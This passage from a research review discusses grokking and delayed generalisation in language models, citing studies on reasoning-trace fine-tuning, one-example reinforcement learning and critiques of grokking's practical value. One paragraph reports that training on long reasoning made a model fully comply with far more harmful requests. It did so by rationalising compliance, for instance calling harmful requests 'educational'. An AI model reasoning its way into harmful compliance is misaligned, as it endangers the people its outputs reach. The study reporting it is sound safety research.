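Recovery depended on the training data. When Ren and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model on the same problems with short human-written solutions of mixed quality, its score on a programming benchmark fell from 37.5% to 20.4%, with little or no recovery. Training on long solutions to Countdown, a simple arithmetic game, raised the GPQA-Diamond score to 53.0%, although the game involves no science. Ren and colleagues infer that procedures such as checking an answer or backing out of a dead end can transfer between subjects.

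Repetition also helped. With the same batch size and number of steps, eight passes over about 2,500 problems gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 46.8% for one pass over about 20,000. But scores fell broadly, including in mathematics, when the researchers overtrained the model by doubling the learning rate, keeping it constant and training for 16 epochs.

The model also had to be capable enough to begin with. A 1.7-billion-weight model trained on the same solutions fell from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH500 and from 9.1% to 7.0% on programming. Its MMLU-Pro score rose from 22.0% to 33.7%, although Ren and colleagues describe its gains as marginal or negative on every benchmark. Size alone doesn't determine the gain, since a 20-billion-weight model from another family, which was weaker at mathematics, gained less than one point on MATH500 from the Countdown data.

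Some abilities worsened and did not recover. Granite-4.1-8B's IFEval score fell from 55.2% to 42.3%. The most serious loss was in safety. The share of harmful requests that the 14-billion-parameter model fully carried out rose from 20.0% to 53.7%. Training on the same problems and final solutions without the long reasoning raised this share to only 23.3%, so the reasoning seems responsible for most of the increase. After training with the long reasoning, the model often generated reasoning in favour of complying, for instance by treating a harmful request as educational.

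### Gains after training accuracy has levelled off

Reinforcement learning on a single problem comes closer to the original definition of grokking, because the model masters its training set. The 2025 paper *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* describes runs in which a model repeatedly attempts one mathematics problem and is rewarded for correct answers. Training accuracy levelled off before step 100, but average test performance improved by a further 3.4% between steps 100 and 1,540. With another problem, average test performance improved by 9.9% between steps 500 and 2,000. This delayed improvement did not occur with about 1,200 problems, where test performance began to fall before training accuracy had levelled off.

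These late gains may be unusually large. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that gains made after training performance plateaus are typically smaller than those made before, whereas in grokking they are larger. Models that took longer to reach the plateau also generalised better.

### Does grokking matter in practice?

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that grokking is a surprising edge case that rarely appears in real applications. It occurs mainly on small algorithmic datasets and weakens as the dataset grows. Researchers have produced it on other kinds of data by greatly enlarging the initial weights. Attempts to observe it in realistic settings had failed when the paper was written, and the sudden jump seen in accuracy often looks less remarkable when loss is plotted instead.

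They object to explanations that fit one phenomenon and predict nothing else. For example, they show that the number of primes among a network's rounded weights tracks test performance in one case of grokking, but trying to control that number would not improve anyone's model. They do not conclude that researchers should stop studying grokking, but would prefer them to use it to test general theories of how networks learn, with more preregistration and more direct comparison of rival explanations.

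Jeffares and van der Schaar consider the objection that nobody can know in advance which theories will prove useful. They reply that such judgements are noisy but better than chance, and that funding bodies already rely on them. They also respond to the objection that curiosity is reason enough, arguing that most researchers in this field want their work to have some practical use eventually.

Others see more practical value in grokking itself. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) argues that shortening the delay matters because more practical tasks now show grokking, and cites structural grokking in language models. This example is weak support because Murty and colleagues trained their networks on artificial sentences. The paper also points to a benefit of faster grokking when the data distribution changes during training. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) suggests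 that late changes in generalisation may matter in physics, where researchers often train to extremely low error and care about rare events.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that high-quality human text is running out, and that grokking suggests much longer training on the same data could improve generalisation. The two pretraining studies provide no evidence for this benefit, because neither examined a model trained many times on the same text. In Vasylenko and colleagues' experiments on long texts, longer training reduced accuracy.

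Jeffares and van der Schaar's criticism applies mainly to the ID delay. They count Murty and colleagues' late OOD gains among the useful results of this research, because these gains show that a model can keep improving after its validation score has levelled off. Such gains can matter even without a sudden jump, as the COGS experiments showed.
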